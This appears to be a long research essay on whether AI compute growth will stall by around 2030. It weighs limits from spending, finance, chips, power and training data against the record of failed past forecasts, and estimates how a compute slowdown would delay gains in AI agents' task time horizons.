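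People who think today's arguments repeat the earlier ones have a strong case here. Nothing drastically reshaped the economy after 2018, yet AI spending grew many times over as a share of it. Carey took 1 percent of GDP, the peak cost of the Manhattan Project, as the most the US government might spend on one experiment. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $416 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. That is well over 1 percent of GDP, though it paid for many projects and not all of them were for AI. Much of the demand also came from buyers that nobody could have counted in 2018, when OpenAI was tiny and Anthropic did not exist. A forecast based on today's cash flows and lenders may likewise leave out future sources of money.

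The other side answers that the condition has become much harder to meet. Carey's ceilings were 2,000 and 20,000 times the cost of the largest experiment, so costs could grow for years without reaching them. Josh You starts from spending of almost 1 percent of world output, which could rise only about a hundredfold even if the world produced nothing but AI data centers. He also doesn't have to guess what a company or government would pay for one model, because his argument rests on how fast total spending would have to grow.

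On a like-for-like basis, the room for growth has shrunk a great deal, but by far less than the figures people sometimes compare, $10 million then and $1 trillion now, would suggest. That comparison sets the cost of one experiment against the spending of an entire industry.

### AI spending as a share of the economy

Companies did not report AI spending separately in 2018, but Nvidia's accounts give a rough upper bound. NVIDIA (2019) reported revenue of $11.7 billion for the year to January 2019, including sales of graphics cards for games. If all of that revenue had come from AI chips, and chips were 60 percent of the cost of a data center, the low end of the range in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, total AI spending would have been about $20 billion. This leaves out the AI chips Google made for itself, but they were very probably worth less than the gaming cards included in the estimate.

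| Measure | 2018 | Share of US GDP | 2026 | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capital expenditure worldwide | At most $20 billion | 0.1% | About $1 trillion | 3% |
| Nvidia's sales (all products in 2018, data centers only in 2026) | $11.7 billion | 0.06% | $430 billion | 1.3% |
| All capital expenditure by Amazon, Google and Microsoft | $68 billion | 0.3% | About $590 billion | 1.8% |

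The shares assume US GDP of $20 trillion in 2018 and $33 trillion in 2026. Nvidia's 2026 figure is four times the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue it reported for the quarter to October. The figures for the three cloud companies come from Fitzgerald's tally for 2018 and the guidance Fitzgerald collected for 2026.

AI spending has risen at least 30-fold as a share of US GDP in eight years. Its share of world output rose from about 0.02 percent to about 0.9 percent. Another 30-fold rise would take AI spending to 90 percent of US GDP, or more than a quarter of world output.

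The three cloud companies' total budgets rose only about fivefold relative to GDP, so the 30-fold rise also reflects a roughly sixfold rise in the share of those budgets that goes to AI. In early 2019, Fitzgerald doubted that cloud infrastructure had made up even half of the three companies' 2018 capital expenditure, since Amazon was also building warehouses and Google was buying offices. Platformonomics reports that by 2025 the big companies were spending overwhelmingly on data centers, with Amazon's retail business the one large exception. The share is already near 100 percent, so it cannot rise sixfold again.

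Capital expenditure by the largest cloud and internet companies was almost $120 billion worldwide in 2018, less than half that of telephone companies, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operator Capex Jumps 43% in 2018 while Telco Spending Remains Flat* (2019). By 2025 Meta, the smallest spender of the big four, was investing more than Saudi Aramco, TSMC and the three large US telephone companies combined.

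The remaining comparisons are with national investment booms. Ahamed (2026), in *The AI spending boom terrifies me*, puts the American railroad boom of the 1870s at 2 to 3 percent of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that AI investment in the United States will average 3.6 percent of GDP from 2025 through 2032, a larger share than canals, railroads, electrification, highways or telecommunications took. If about 70 percent of the spending is in the United States, as Epoch AI assumes for the big cloud companies, domestic AI investment in 2026 is about 2 percent of GDP, at the bottom of the railroad range.

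Past booms don't set a ceiling on AI spending, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects this boom to surpass them all. But at current growth rates, spending would soon reach even a generous ceiling. Suppose worldwide AI spending could reach 10 percent of US GDP, with 7 percent spent in the US, more than twice the railroad share. If spending grows 70 percent a year and GDP grows 5 percent, spending would rise from today's 3 percent to 10 percent in two and a half years, by spring 2029. At the same growth rates, rising from the 2018 level to 3 percent would have taken at least seven years.

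### Money

Companies can sell bonds or shares within weeks, far faster than anyone can build a factory or a power station. Spending that earns revenue also helps fund further spending. The forecasts depend on how much more money investors can provide, and against what collateral.

In 2018 Google's capital expenditure jumped to 18 percent of its revenue, which Fitzgerald called a big spike. In 2025 Meta spent 44 percent of its revenue and Microsoft 39 percent. The four largest spenders put about 72 percent of their operating cash flow into capital projects that year, according to Platformonomics. In 2020 they and Oracle had spent only about $97 billion, according to Van Nieuwerburgh, so for several years they could raise their budgets without outside funding. They can no longer do so now that spending has caught up with operating cash flow.

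Tech companies are turning to outside finance for data centers. Meta owns 20 percent of its $27 billion Hyperion project in Louisiana, while other investors put up most of the money. Meta will rent the data centers and has guaranteed the investors' returns if it does not renew the lease. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a wider shift toward leases, joint ventures, project debt and private credit. These arrangements bring in more lenders, but the lenders still depend on a small number of tenants to repay them.

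Even the buildout that Van Nieuwerburgh projects would not sustain the recent growth in AI compute. It would bring 183 gigawatts of US capacity into service by 2032. If the country had 5 to 10 gigawatts of AI data centers in 2025, their power would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 a year. Chips do about 1.28 times as much work per watt each year, so compute would grow about twofold a year, half the pace of the leading labs. The projected cost, including work on projects that finish after 2032, is $10.3 trillion.

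The case that the argument has improved is stronger for spending limits. The logic is still Carey's, and strong AI revenue could raise any ceiling an analyst names today. But spending is now so large that tripling the ceiling would allow only two or three more years of growth at recent rates, and the easy increases have already happened.

### Chips

The chip industry has the money to build new factories. NVIDIA earned $65.3 billion in a single quarter of 2026, more than TSMC plans to invest in the whole year, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter. It earned $4.1 billion in all of its 2019 fiscal year. Buyers are far better able to pay for factories now than in 2018.

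Supply takes years to respond to this money. TSMC has doubled its investment, ASML had planned to raise its capacity by about 30 percent a year, and SK Hynix considers its memory output effectively sold out through 2029. Buyers can put down a deposit to reserve a place in the queue, but they can't make the plants open much sooner.

Until now, AI companies have grown faster than chip factories by taking capacity that would have gone to others. AI chips took about 11 percent of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, but if their use doubles every year, the share will reach about 40 percent in 2028. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected factory limits to constrain growth around the same time. The leading labs have also been taking chips that would have gone to other AI users, and five of them already had about 38 percent of the cumulative total at the end of 2025.

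The newer forecasters have improved most on chips. Lohn and Musser assumed that chip output would stay at its 2021 level while demand grew elevenfold a year. Josh You uses recent data for both rates, comparing roughly fourfold annual growth in demand at OpenAI and Anthropic with supply that grows 2.5 to 3 times a year. The two companies can outgrow supply only by using chips that others hold, and that pool is shrinking.

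The limit on chips need not be permanent. Factories now under construction will largely determine chip output through 2028, so a shortage is a good reason to expect slower growth until then. After that, output depends on factories that companies could still order, so the argument is again about money and who bears the loss if demand falls.

### Power

No forecaster in the table named electricity as the limit before 2024, so today's power arguments don't repeat an earlier forecast. They can still repeat an earlier mistake by treating the capacity available today as the maximum possible.

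For about two decades, data-center builders relied on power equipment left over from older industries. Patel and Dean report that Google's first data center stood across from a former aluminum plant, and that the big companies were used to taking over equipment from old steel mills and car factories. AI campuses have outgrown that supply. The 183 gigawatts in Van Nieuwerburgh's projection, if used around the clock, would equal 38 percent of average US power generation in 2023.

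Money can do a lot to ease the power limit, because power is a small part of a data center's cost. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a 200-megawatt campus at about $8.2 billion, of which new power infrastructure accounts for $0.4 billion. Patel and Dean note that the three largest makers of gas turbines expect to sell about $100 billion worth over five years, enough for roughly 100 gigawatts, and invest a combined $5 billion a year across all their divisions. By their calculation, if data-center companies paid double, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment, and generation would rise from about 7 percent of a data center's cost to 14 percent.

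Higher prices would not produce more turbines right away, because several major manufacturers have sold out their main product lines for three to four years. But builders could use less new equipment by drawing on spare capacity in existing transmission lines. A Duke University study that Patel and Dean cite found that these lines had room for 76 gigawatts if data centers agreed to cut their demand for about 22 hours a year. In the most bullish scenarios, that would cover growth only until 2028.

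Workers may be scarcer than equipment. The Abilene site has a workforce of more than 5,000 for 1.2 gigawatts. Patel and Dean scale this up to 417,000 workers for 100 gigawatts, assuming companies build it all at the same time. The United States has about 800,000 electricians. If construction were spread over five years and each site took two years, about 170,000 workers would be needed at a time. Patel and Dean expect that high pay could attract enough people from other work, at least for the next few years.

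The case that today's limits repeat the earlier ones is stronger for power. One reader of their post objected that nobody ran a 1-gigawatt data center and that there was nowhere in the United States to plug one in. By May 2026 the largest site had reached roughly that size. The exception is a single campus much above 5 gigawatts, which permits and transmission lines could delay for years no matter how much the developer paid. A developer can avoid this by splitting its largest runs among several sites, with some loss of efficiency.

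### Training data

Text differs in kind from the other limits because companies can hire people to write some more of it, but not tens of trillions of words. But they can buy substitutes such as rephrased web pages, video and practice problems, and a company with spare chips can produce many of these quickly.

Epoch AI later estimated that there are 300 trillion usable tokens, and the room for growth within that limit has shrunk fast. The largest dataset of 2022 held about 2.5 trillion tokens, which left room for a 120-fold increase. The largest disclosed dataset holds 40 trillion, which leaves room for a 7.5-fold increase. Because the need for text grows only with the square root of compute, compute can still rise about 56-fold. At fourfold growth a year from 2025, that would take nearly three years, until 2028, which matches the revised date.

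But the case that today's forecasts repeat the earlier ones is also stronger here. The first predicted date for running out of data passed without a stall, and the forecasters raised their estimate of the supply 30-fold. Developers were still learning to use the stock they had measured, and the same could be true of the current estimate of 300 trillion tokens. A second increase that large would be harder to achieve, though, because most of the first came from better filtering and repeated passes over the same data, and recent experiments suggest that large models gain less from repeated passes.

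Unlike a shortage of money, chips or power, a shortage of text wouldn't prevent a training run, but the developer would get less for its money.

### Ways out, used and unused

Growth since 2018 has relied on a series of one-time gains. The table shows how much of each remains, starting from the earliest year with a usable figure.

| Way out | Starting position | Latest position | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
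| Small AI budgets | At most 0.1% of US GDP (2018) | About 3% (2026) | About threefold before 10% |
| Big companies' spending on other things | Perhaps most of their capital expenditure (2018) | Data centers take nearly all | Little |
| Leading-edge wafers used by other industries | AI used about 11% (2024–2025) | TSMC's two best processes cannot meet demand (2026) | At most ninefold, by outbidding others |
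| AI chips used outside the leading labs | OpenAI had about 6% of all chips sold (2024) | OpenAI had about 9%; five labs had 38% of running chips (2025) | At most 2.6-fold for the five together |
| Share of the world's AI chips in one run | No comparable figure | About 2.5% (2025) | 6- to 16-fold |
| Lower numerical precision | 16-bit training (2024) | Partly 8-bit | Up to twofold |
| Longer training runs | 72 days for Llama 3.1 (2024) | Perhaps 120 days for Grok-3 (2025) | About twofold before nine months |
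| Nvidia's gross margin | 61% (2018) | 75% (2026) | 1.2- to 1.5-fold |

When compute grows fourfold a year, a twofold gain provides six months of growth. The largest gain left to the biggest training runs is a greater share of the world's chips, which would provide between 16 months and two years of growth. A company can get that share only by taking chips from other work, such as experiments and serving customers, but the largest runs could then keep growing for a while after growth in the world's chip stock slowed.

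Nvidia's margin is unusual because it has widened since 2018. One reply under *Slowdown After 2028* puts Nvidia's products at $22 billion of the roughly $50 billion that a gigawatt of data center costs. If the margin fell back to 61 percent, its products would cost 35 percent less and the whole data center 15 percent less. The same money would then buy 1.2 times as much compute, equal to about six weeks of growth at a fourfold annual rate. If the margin fell to zero, the gain would equal three and a half months of growth.

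Any list of one-time gains is probably incomplete. Nesov was wary of counting such gains in a forecast, because they probably make up the long-run improvement in chips and people notice different ones at different times. Carey allowed for one technical way to avoid a stall, which was hardware that made calculation 1,000 times cheaper than the trend. That hardware has not arrived, but developers found gains he had not listed, such as lower precision and longer training runs.

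But higher spending accounted for more than half of the growth in the largest runs. If spending stopped rising and chips kept improving by a factor of 1.4 a year, engineers would need to find a further gain of almost threefold every year to keep compute growing fourfold annually.

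## What the failed forecasts do and do not show about 2030

Forecasters have announced the end of fast compute growth several times, and growth has continued. Many of the one-time gains that sustained it after 2018 surprised someone who had forecast a stall. This record counts against the newer arguments for a stall, but less than their critics suggest, because it contains few separate tests and because people who expected too much compute missed by about as much as people who expected too little.

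### Few tests, mostly on the same data

Only three of the main stall forecasts have reached their dates: Carey's, Lohn and Musser's, and the first one about text. The other forecasts are for dates still in the future, although early data count against Edelman and Ho's.

These forecasts share much of their evidence. Carey extended the trendline that OpenAI published in 2018, as did Lohn and Musser. *On AI and Compute* relied on Carey's dates, and Garfinkel cited him for the claim that the trend would run into physical and financial limits within the decade. Epoch AI's 2022 projection, which is still open, used new data on compute but kept Carey's budget method, and its fastest and slowest price trends match his. Compute grew more slowly than the trendline, so every date based on it was wrong for the same reason. The text forecast drew mostly on other data, so the record amounts to about two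 independent tests.

A list of failed warnings also leaves out the warnings that came true. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander (2024) criticized people who argue that because an old fear about coffee came to nothing, fears about AI will too. He wrote that anyone who draws a general rule from such cases has to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, such as tobacco or lead in gasoline. An example chosen because it fits the argument proves almost nothing, since everyone already knew at least one such case existed. The stall forecasts are a better sample because they all address one question and include most of the prominent attempts to answer it. They still need a matching list of forecasts that were too high.

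### Forecasts that were too high

OpenAI cautioned in 2018 that past trends could not show how long the growth would continue, but Brockman's five-year forecast to Congress was a thousand times too high. Amodei suggested that a $10 billion model might exist by 2025, a figure 4 to 17 times the estimated rental cost of Grok 4.

Optimists and pessimists made errors of similar size. People who extended the 2018 trendline expected compute to grow about 11-fold a year. People who read Carey as predicting a stall expected growth of 1.2 to 1.8 times a year after 2021. Compute actually grew 4 to 5 times a year, so the optimists' rate was two to three times too high and the pessimists' was two to four times too low.

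Even Carey's ceiling allowed for more compute than anyone is known to have used. By his corrected figures, a company would have spent $20 billion on one experiment in 2022, 2,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, and each dollar would have bought 2 to 11 times as much calculation as in 2018. The experiment would have used:

1.6e23 × 2,000 × (2 to 11) ≈ 6e26 to 4e27 FLOP

Grok 4 used about 5e26 FLOP three years later. Carey meant his figures as upper bounds, so this was not a failed prediction, but it shows that a forecaster can name a stall date that looks too early and still overestimate how much compute there will be on that date.

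Sam Altman's $7 trillion is the best-known optimistic figure, but it is hard to score as a forecast. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he wanted to raise up to that much for AI chips, which Fortune (2024) calculated was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023. Altman did not confirm the sum. When Intel's chief executive asked him about it on stage, Fortune reported, he spoke only of a "kernel of truth." Tom's Hardware, citing the New York Times, reported that he had asked for 36 new chip plants, that TSMC executives had dismissed the idea, and that OpenAI later talked of hundreds of billions of dollars instead.

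Optimists can also be right about the direction but several years early. No one raised the $7 trillion in Altman's reported 2024 plan, but the plan had no public deadline, and in August 2025 he told reporters to expect OpenAI to spend "trillions of dollars" on data centers in the not very distant future, according to Fortune (2025). S&P Global Market Intelligence now expects five cloud companies to spend $5.8 trillion from 2026 through 2030. Altman's figure was far too high for one company's project in 2024, but it is close to this mainstream forecast for a large part of the industry.

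Other high forecasts cannot be checked yet or were never meant as predictions. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025 that the leading AI company would use about 10 gigawatts by December 2027, which is in line with OpenAI's plans. In an economic model that Edelman and Ho mention, it was optimal to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, about 25 times what the world is spending this year. Epoch AI called the result dubious. Financial analysts' forecasts have mostly been too low.

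### Two readings of the misses

The failures of past stall forecasts have two possible interpretations. Such arguments may carry no information about when growth will slow. Or they may be right that growth will slow but several years early, because forecasters find a real limit but underestimate how far people can push it.

A small calculation shows how well the misses separate these readings. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose a sharp slowdown means that the yearly growth factor falls by half or more, as it did around 2018, and consider three possibilities:

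- Stall arguments are roughly on time. A given forecast then misses 30 percent of the time.
- They are several years early. A forecast misses 90 percent of the time.
- They carry no information. Growth has broken sharply once in the 14 years since 2012, or about 7 percent of years, so it gets through a four-year period unbroken about 75 percent of the time (0.93^4 ≈ 0.75), and a random date misses that often.

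We give each possibility the same starting probability. After each miss, we multiply the probabilities by 0.3, 0.9 and 0.75, then rescale them to add up to one. The last column also depends on the chance of a sharp slowdown by 2030 under each possibility, which we assume is 80 percent if the newer arguments are on time, 35 percent if they are early and 25 percent, the historical rate over four years, if they carry no information.

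| Independent misses | On time | Several years early | No information | Chance of a sharp slowdown by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 47% |
| 1 | 15% | 46% | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 6% | 55% | 38% | 34% |
| 3 | 2% | 62% | 36% | 32% |

The misses quickly make it unlikely that stall arguments are on time, and the first miss lowers that probability the most. They barely help distinguish whether the arguments are early or carry no information, because misses are likely in both cases. Each miss favors "early" over "no information" by only 0.9 to 0.75, or 1.2 to 1, so it would take 13 independent misses to reach odds of ten to one. As misses accumulate, the chance of a slowdown by 2030 stops falling at about a third, because failed forecasts can cancel the extra confidence that a stall argument provides but not the ordinary chance that a fast trend breaks.

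The result also depends on how the record is scored. With two independent tests, the chance in the table is 34 percent. A reader who thinks the newer arguments share only half their reasoning with the older ones could count those two misses as one, which gives 38 percent. Carey's own claim, that tenfold growth could not last, was correct. If the third forecast in the last row were scored as a hit instead of a miss, the chance would be 40 percent.

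The number of misses is weak evidence about 2030, so it helps to look at how the predicted dates have moved. A date should hold roughly steady as it approaches if forecasters have found a real limit, and keep receding if their arguments are empty. Forecasts about spending have looked more like a steady date since 2022, as Epoch AI's researchers, Nesov and Josh You in turn named dates within a few years of 2030. These forecasters use similar data and probably read one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The text forecast has looked more like a receding date, moving from 2024 to 2028 in under two years.

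If stall arguments carry no information, the best forecast for 2030 is the recent trend of 4 to 5 times a year, with the ordinary risk of a break. If they predict stalls too early, the forecast depends on how early. Correcting Carey's growth rate makes his company limit three to five years later, and correcting Lohn and Musser's makes their chip limit four to six years later. The same delay would put Nesov's slowdown between 2031 and 2035. But the newer forecasters already start from measured growth rates, so adding the whole delay would correct the same mistake twice. They could still repeat the mistake of setting a ceiling too low, as the first text forecast did, though a spending ceiling three times too low would make a forecast only two or three years too early.

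### Why the arithmetic of spending gives no date

Each failed forecast shows that a ceiling was higher than the forecaster thought. However many fail, they cannot show that there is no ceiling, because AI spending is part of the economy and cannot grow faster than the whole economy forever. In 2026 it is about 0.9 percent of world output. If it grew 70 percent a year while output grew 5 percent, AI spending would equal all of world output in 2036. If AI raised economic growth to 20 percent a year, that would happen in about 2040.

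These are the last conceivable dates, and spending growth has to slow well before them. The arithmetic is just as consistent with a slowdown in 2027 or 2034 as with one in 2030. A forecast of 2030 also requires a claim about what share investors will accept, and all the failed budget forecasts got either a claim of this kind or the growth rate wrong.

Intel co-founder Gordon Moore applied the same reasoning to his own industry. In *Keynote Transcript*, Moore (2003) said that when he last plotted the industry's revenue and the world's GDP, the curves crossed in 2017. Since the industry could not take over the whole economy, he concluded that "it has to slow down," but he did not say when. He also rejected the image of a wall and expected growth to degrade "rather gracefully."

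### Moore's law and clock speeds

Engineers have wrongly forecast the end of Moore's law for decades, and Moore himself misjudged several limits. In the same speech he recalled thinking that chip features could not get much smaller than one micron, and later that a quarter of a micron might be the end. By 2003 manufacturers were producing chips with features smaller than a tenth of a micron. He had also thought that a transistor's insulating layers would fail below 100 nanometers, and that a million-dollar manufacturing tool would be too expensive. By then the layers had shrunk to a few nanometers, and the tools cost more than $10 million.

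Moore had once been wrong in the other direction. In 1975 he forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for another five years and then every two years. The slowdown came almost at once. He had the new rate about right, but he got the timing wrong because he had counted on a type of memory chip that never worked out.

The industry made both kinds of error in the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, a shared plan by hundreds of engineers. The 1999 edition warned of a "Red Brick Wall," a set of requirements with no known solution, which could stop transistors from shrinking further by 2005. The 2001 edition brought the date forward to 2003, but transistors kept shrinking. The 2001 edition also projected that clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, would rise from 1.7 gigahertz in 2001 to 5.2 in 2005, 11.5 in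 2010 and 28.8 in 2016 (figures reproduced in Kahng 2002, *ITRS-2001 Overview*).

Clock speeds stalled instead, flattening sharply around the beginning of 2003, according to Dr. Dobb's. The earlier trend implied 10-gigahertz processors, but Intel's ran at 3.4, and the company abandoned its plans for a 4-gigahertz chip in 2004. The reason was heat. For decades, smaller transistors had used proportionally less power, so a chip of a given size stayed about as hot as before. This relationship, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s, according to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, partly because tiny transistors leak current even when off.

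Engineers knew about the problem long before it stopped them. Robert Dennard and his colleagues pointed out in 1974 that leakage would not shrink along with everything else, as the forum comment *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* recounts. Kahng warned in his 2002 slides that designers could no longer double clock speed with each generation. Yet the roadmap kept its high projections until 2007, when it cut expected growth in clock speed from about 17 percent a year to 8 percent and first listed the limit on power among the reasons. The earlier figures may have been targets for suppliers more than predictions. Asked about this, Dennard replied that betting against Moore's law "was often a losing game."

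Someone in 2002 who reasoned only from the record of failed warnings would have expected clock speeds to keep rising. Instead, clock speeds stalled because of a limit on power, though computing continued to grow. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes how that limit pushed the industry toward parallel chips, which do many calculations at once at a modest speed. AI training later grew mainly by using more and more of these chips. A limit on one quantity, such as the power available at a single campus, could likewise change how companies expand without slowing the growth of the world's compute stock.

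Forecasts on both sides of this question have done poorly. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* compares predictions that Moore's law would die with predictions of 10-terahertz chips and finds that the outcome fell somewhere in between. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, an optimist's review of his own 2021 forecasts, reports mixed results. The industry's roadmap had delayed one key target for feature size from 2028 to 2033, and the memory cells built into TSMC's processors had stopped shrinking between two generations. AI chips had nonetheless become much faster, and funding had grown as he expected. He was also no longer sure of his earlier claim that trends tend to stop suddenly and for physical reasons. Growth in the density of ordinary memory chips, for example, had suddenly slowed to about a doubling every decade and then continued at that rate.

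### The bet on metals

The other obvious comparison is with forecasts that the world will run out of resources. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to exhaust raw materials, accepted a bet from the economist Julian Simon, who expected human ingenuity to keep them cheap. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten and staked $200 on each. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in 1990 after inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. All five were cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.

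Simon was lucky in the decade his bet covered, though people often cite the bet as proof that warnings of scarcity fail. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, examined the same metals from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most ten-year bets, 61 percent of 98 according to HumanProgress. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) checked each metal separately over calendar decades and found a roughly even split.

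The bet was also a poor test of what the two men believed, because their claims were about the long run and prices over ten years depend heavily on politics and recessions. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, adds that prices measure how scarce one resource is compared with others, so they give little evidence of whether all of them are running out. It would be a similar mistake to treat rising chip prices as proof of a stall, since prices can rise while output grows fast.

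Over the long run, Simon's view has held up better. Our World in Data reports that the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel each year as in 1900, while prices have hardly changed. This supports those who doubt a compute wall, since producers kept finding more metal when customers paid for it.

But producers had more than a century to do it. A 40-fold rise over about 120 years is growth of 3 percent a year, and a 250-fold rise is less than 5 percent. The output of AI chips has been growing about 150 percent a year, and the leading companies want it to grow faster. Metals also became more expensive in about half of the decades since 1900, though supply eventually caught up. A forecast of a stall by 2030 needs only a few years of lagging supply to come true, and the history of metals does not suggest that such lags are rare.

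### A slowdown that people choose

Growth could also slow because governments or companies decide to slow it. In 2026 several proposals called for deliberately pacing the development of the most capable AI systems, and Kaplan discussed ways to measure those systems for that purpose. If such a policy took effect in 2028 and training compute leveled off, Nesov would be right about the date, but his argument that money would run short would remain untested.

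Prices would help distinguish a shortage of chips or power from a rule limiting large training runs. In a shortage, rental prices stay high and buyers wait for equipment. Under such a rule, companies would use their chips to serve customers or rent them out, which would push prices down. The largest training run could stop growing while the world's compute stock kept expanding at the old rate.

Some cases would be harder to classify. A county that refuses to permit a data center makes a political choice, but a forecaster who named permits as a cause of long lead times has predicted its effect. Epoch AI counted tight regulation separately from chip and energy shortages. To get credit for predicting a slowdown, a forecaster has to name its cause in advance.

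## Whether slower compute growth would slow AI progress

If compute grew half as fast after 2028, AI models would not necessarily improve half as fast, because better methods also make models more capable. Stall forecasters usually say little about how much slower compute growth would slow AI progress. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov wrote that if the models of about 2030 lacked crucial abilities, the next advances might take decades. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a formula for the effect and estimates how long a slowdown would delay particular abilities.

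### Why task length might follow compute

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks that the agent completes half the time. Task length is the number of hours the work takes a skilled human. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. OpenAI's research compute, which includes experiments as well as final training runs, also grew at a steady rate.

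Whitfill and colleagues assume that an agent's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers raise that efficiency by running experiments, and experiments need compute too. Good ideas also become harder to find, so a lab that ran the same number of experiments every year would make less and less progress. If compute for experiments grows at a constant rate, efficiency settles into constant growth as well, in proportion to the growth of the experiments. Slower compute growth therefore hurts twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments to improve the algorithms. In symbols:

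growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth in compute

Growth here means doublings per year. The number γ is how many times the time horizon doubles when training compute doubles and the algorithms stay the same, and r is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of experimental compute. Assuming training runs and experiments take constant shares of total compute, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

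Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.45, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI put r at about 0.95. With those values, if compute grows fourfold a year (two doublings), the horizon doubles 1.8 times a year, or about once every seven months, which matches METR's finding. If compute only doubled each year, the horizon would double every 14 months.

### The check on Llama and Qwen

The formula holds only if γ stays constant as models grow. To test this, the team compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose developers kept the training methods nearly the same across sizes. They estimated most time horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

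The time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91 percent of the variation within each group of models. The line flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its small and large models on the same text. Adjusting for that raised the share explained to 95 percent.

This supports a constant γ over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the team did not consider it decisive, since it covers only two model families and the returns still seemed to diminish slightly. It also doesn't test the most disputed part of the argument, whether algorithms improve more slowly when experiments get less compute, because it compares models built with the same algorithms.

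### The delay under OpenAI's projections

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending through 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that total compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute roughly follows its past trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

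In this scenario of slower compute growth, AI agents complete one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, they reach this milestone seven years late. Harder milestones are delayed longer because they were already further off, so more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

In the slow scenario, AI reaches one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability only about two years late, but one-month tasks about four years late. A month is about four working weeks, so going from one to the other takes two doublings of task length, or 14 months on the old trend. The two added years of delay bring this to about 38 months. By the formula, that corresponds to compute growing about 1.7-fold a year instead of fourfold, which is close to what Nesov's 2026 estimates imply for the largest runs after 2029.

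If returns to compute diminish, as the Llama and Qwen data weakly suggest, the delays are longer, at seven years instead of two for one-week tasks. But the projected slowdown is based on the plans of one company, OpenAI, for years it had not yet budgeted, and Whitfill and colleagues called the scenario mainly illustrative. Financial analysts have mostly forecast too little AI spending, and OpenAI's figures for 2029 and 2030 may also be too low.

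### The assumption that rules out runaway research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, rather than researchers' labor, limits algorithmic progress. This excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems speed up AI research, produce better AI systems and repeat the cycle without needing more chips. They acknowledge this exclusion and say their forecast holds only until such a process begins.

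An appendix relaxes the assumption by letting progress depend on human researchers too. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6 times a year. If hiring continued at that pace while compute growth halved, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45 percent instead of 50.

AI systems that do research would add labor much faster than hiring can. On the appendix's figures, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold, effective research labor would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold to make up for it. AI would have to multiply researchers' productivity by more than four every year, on top of hiring.

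The best evidence on whether this has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current speedup. Estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on the analysis, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

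Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent figure. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that compute accounts for part of the acceleration. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the pace of software progress depends on labor to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. Once the extra compute is counted, AI's share falls below half.

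In that formula, labor alone would have to rise 3.5-fold to double the pace. Offsetting a halving of compute growth would take a slightly larger increase in labor every year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but stall forecasts cover a much longer period.

The speedup may also have little to do with AI assistance. Epoch AI found that progress on its index of model capabilities sped up by 90 percent in April 2024 and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent that October, as companies began to rely on reinforcement learning. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 jump came mostly from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's made a similar jump only in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic adopted reinforcement learning at scale a year later.

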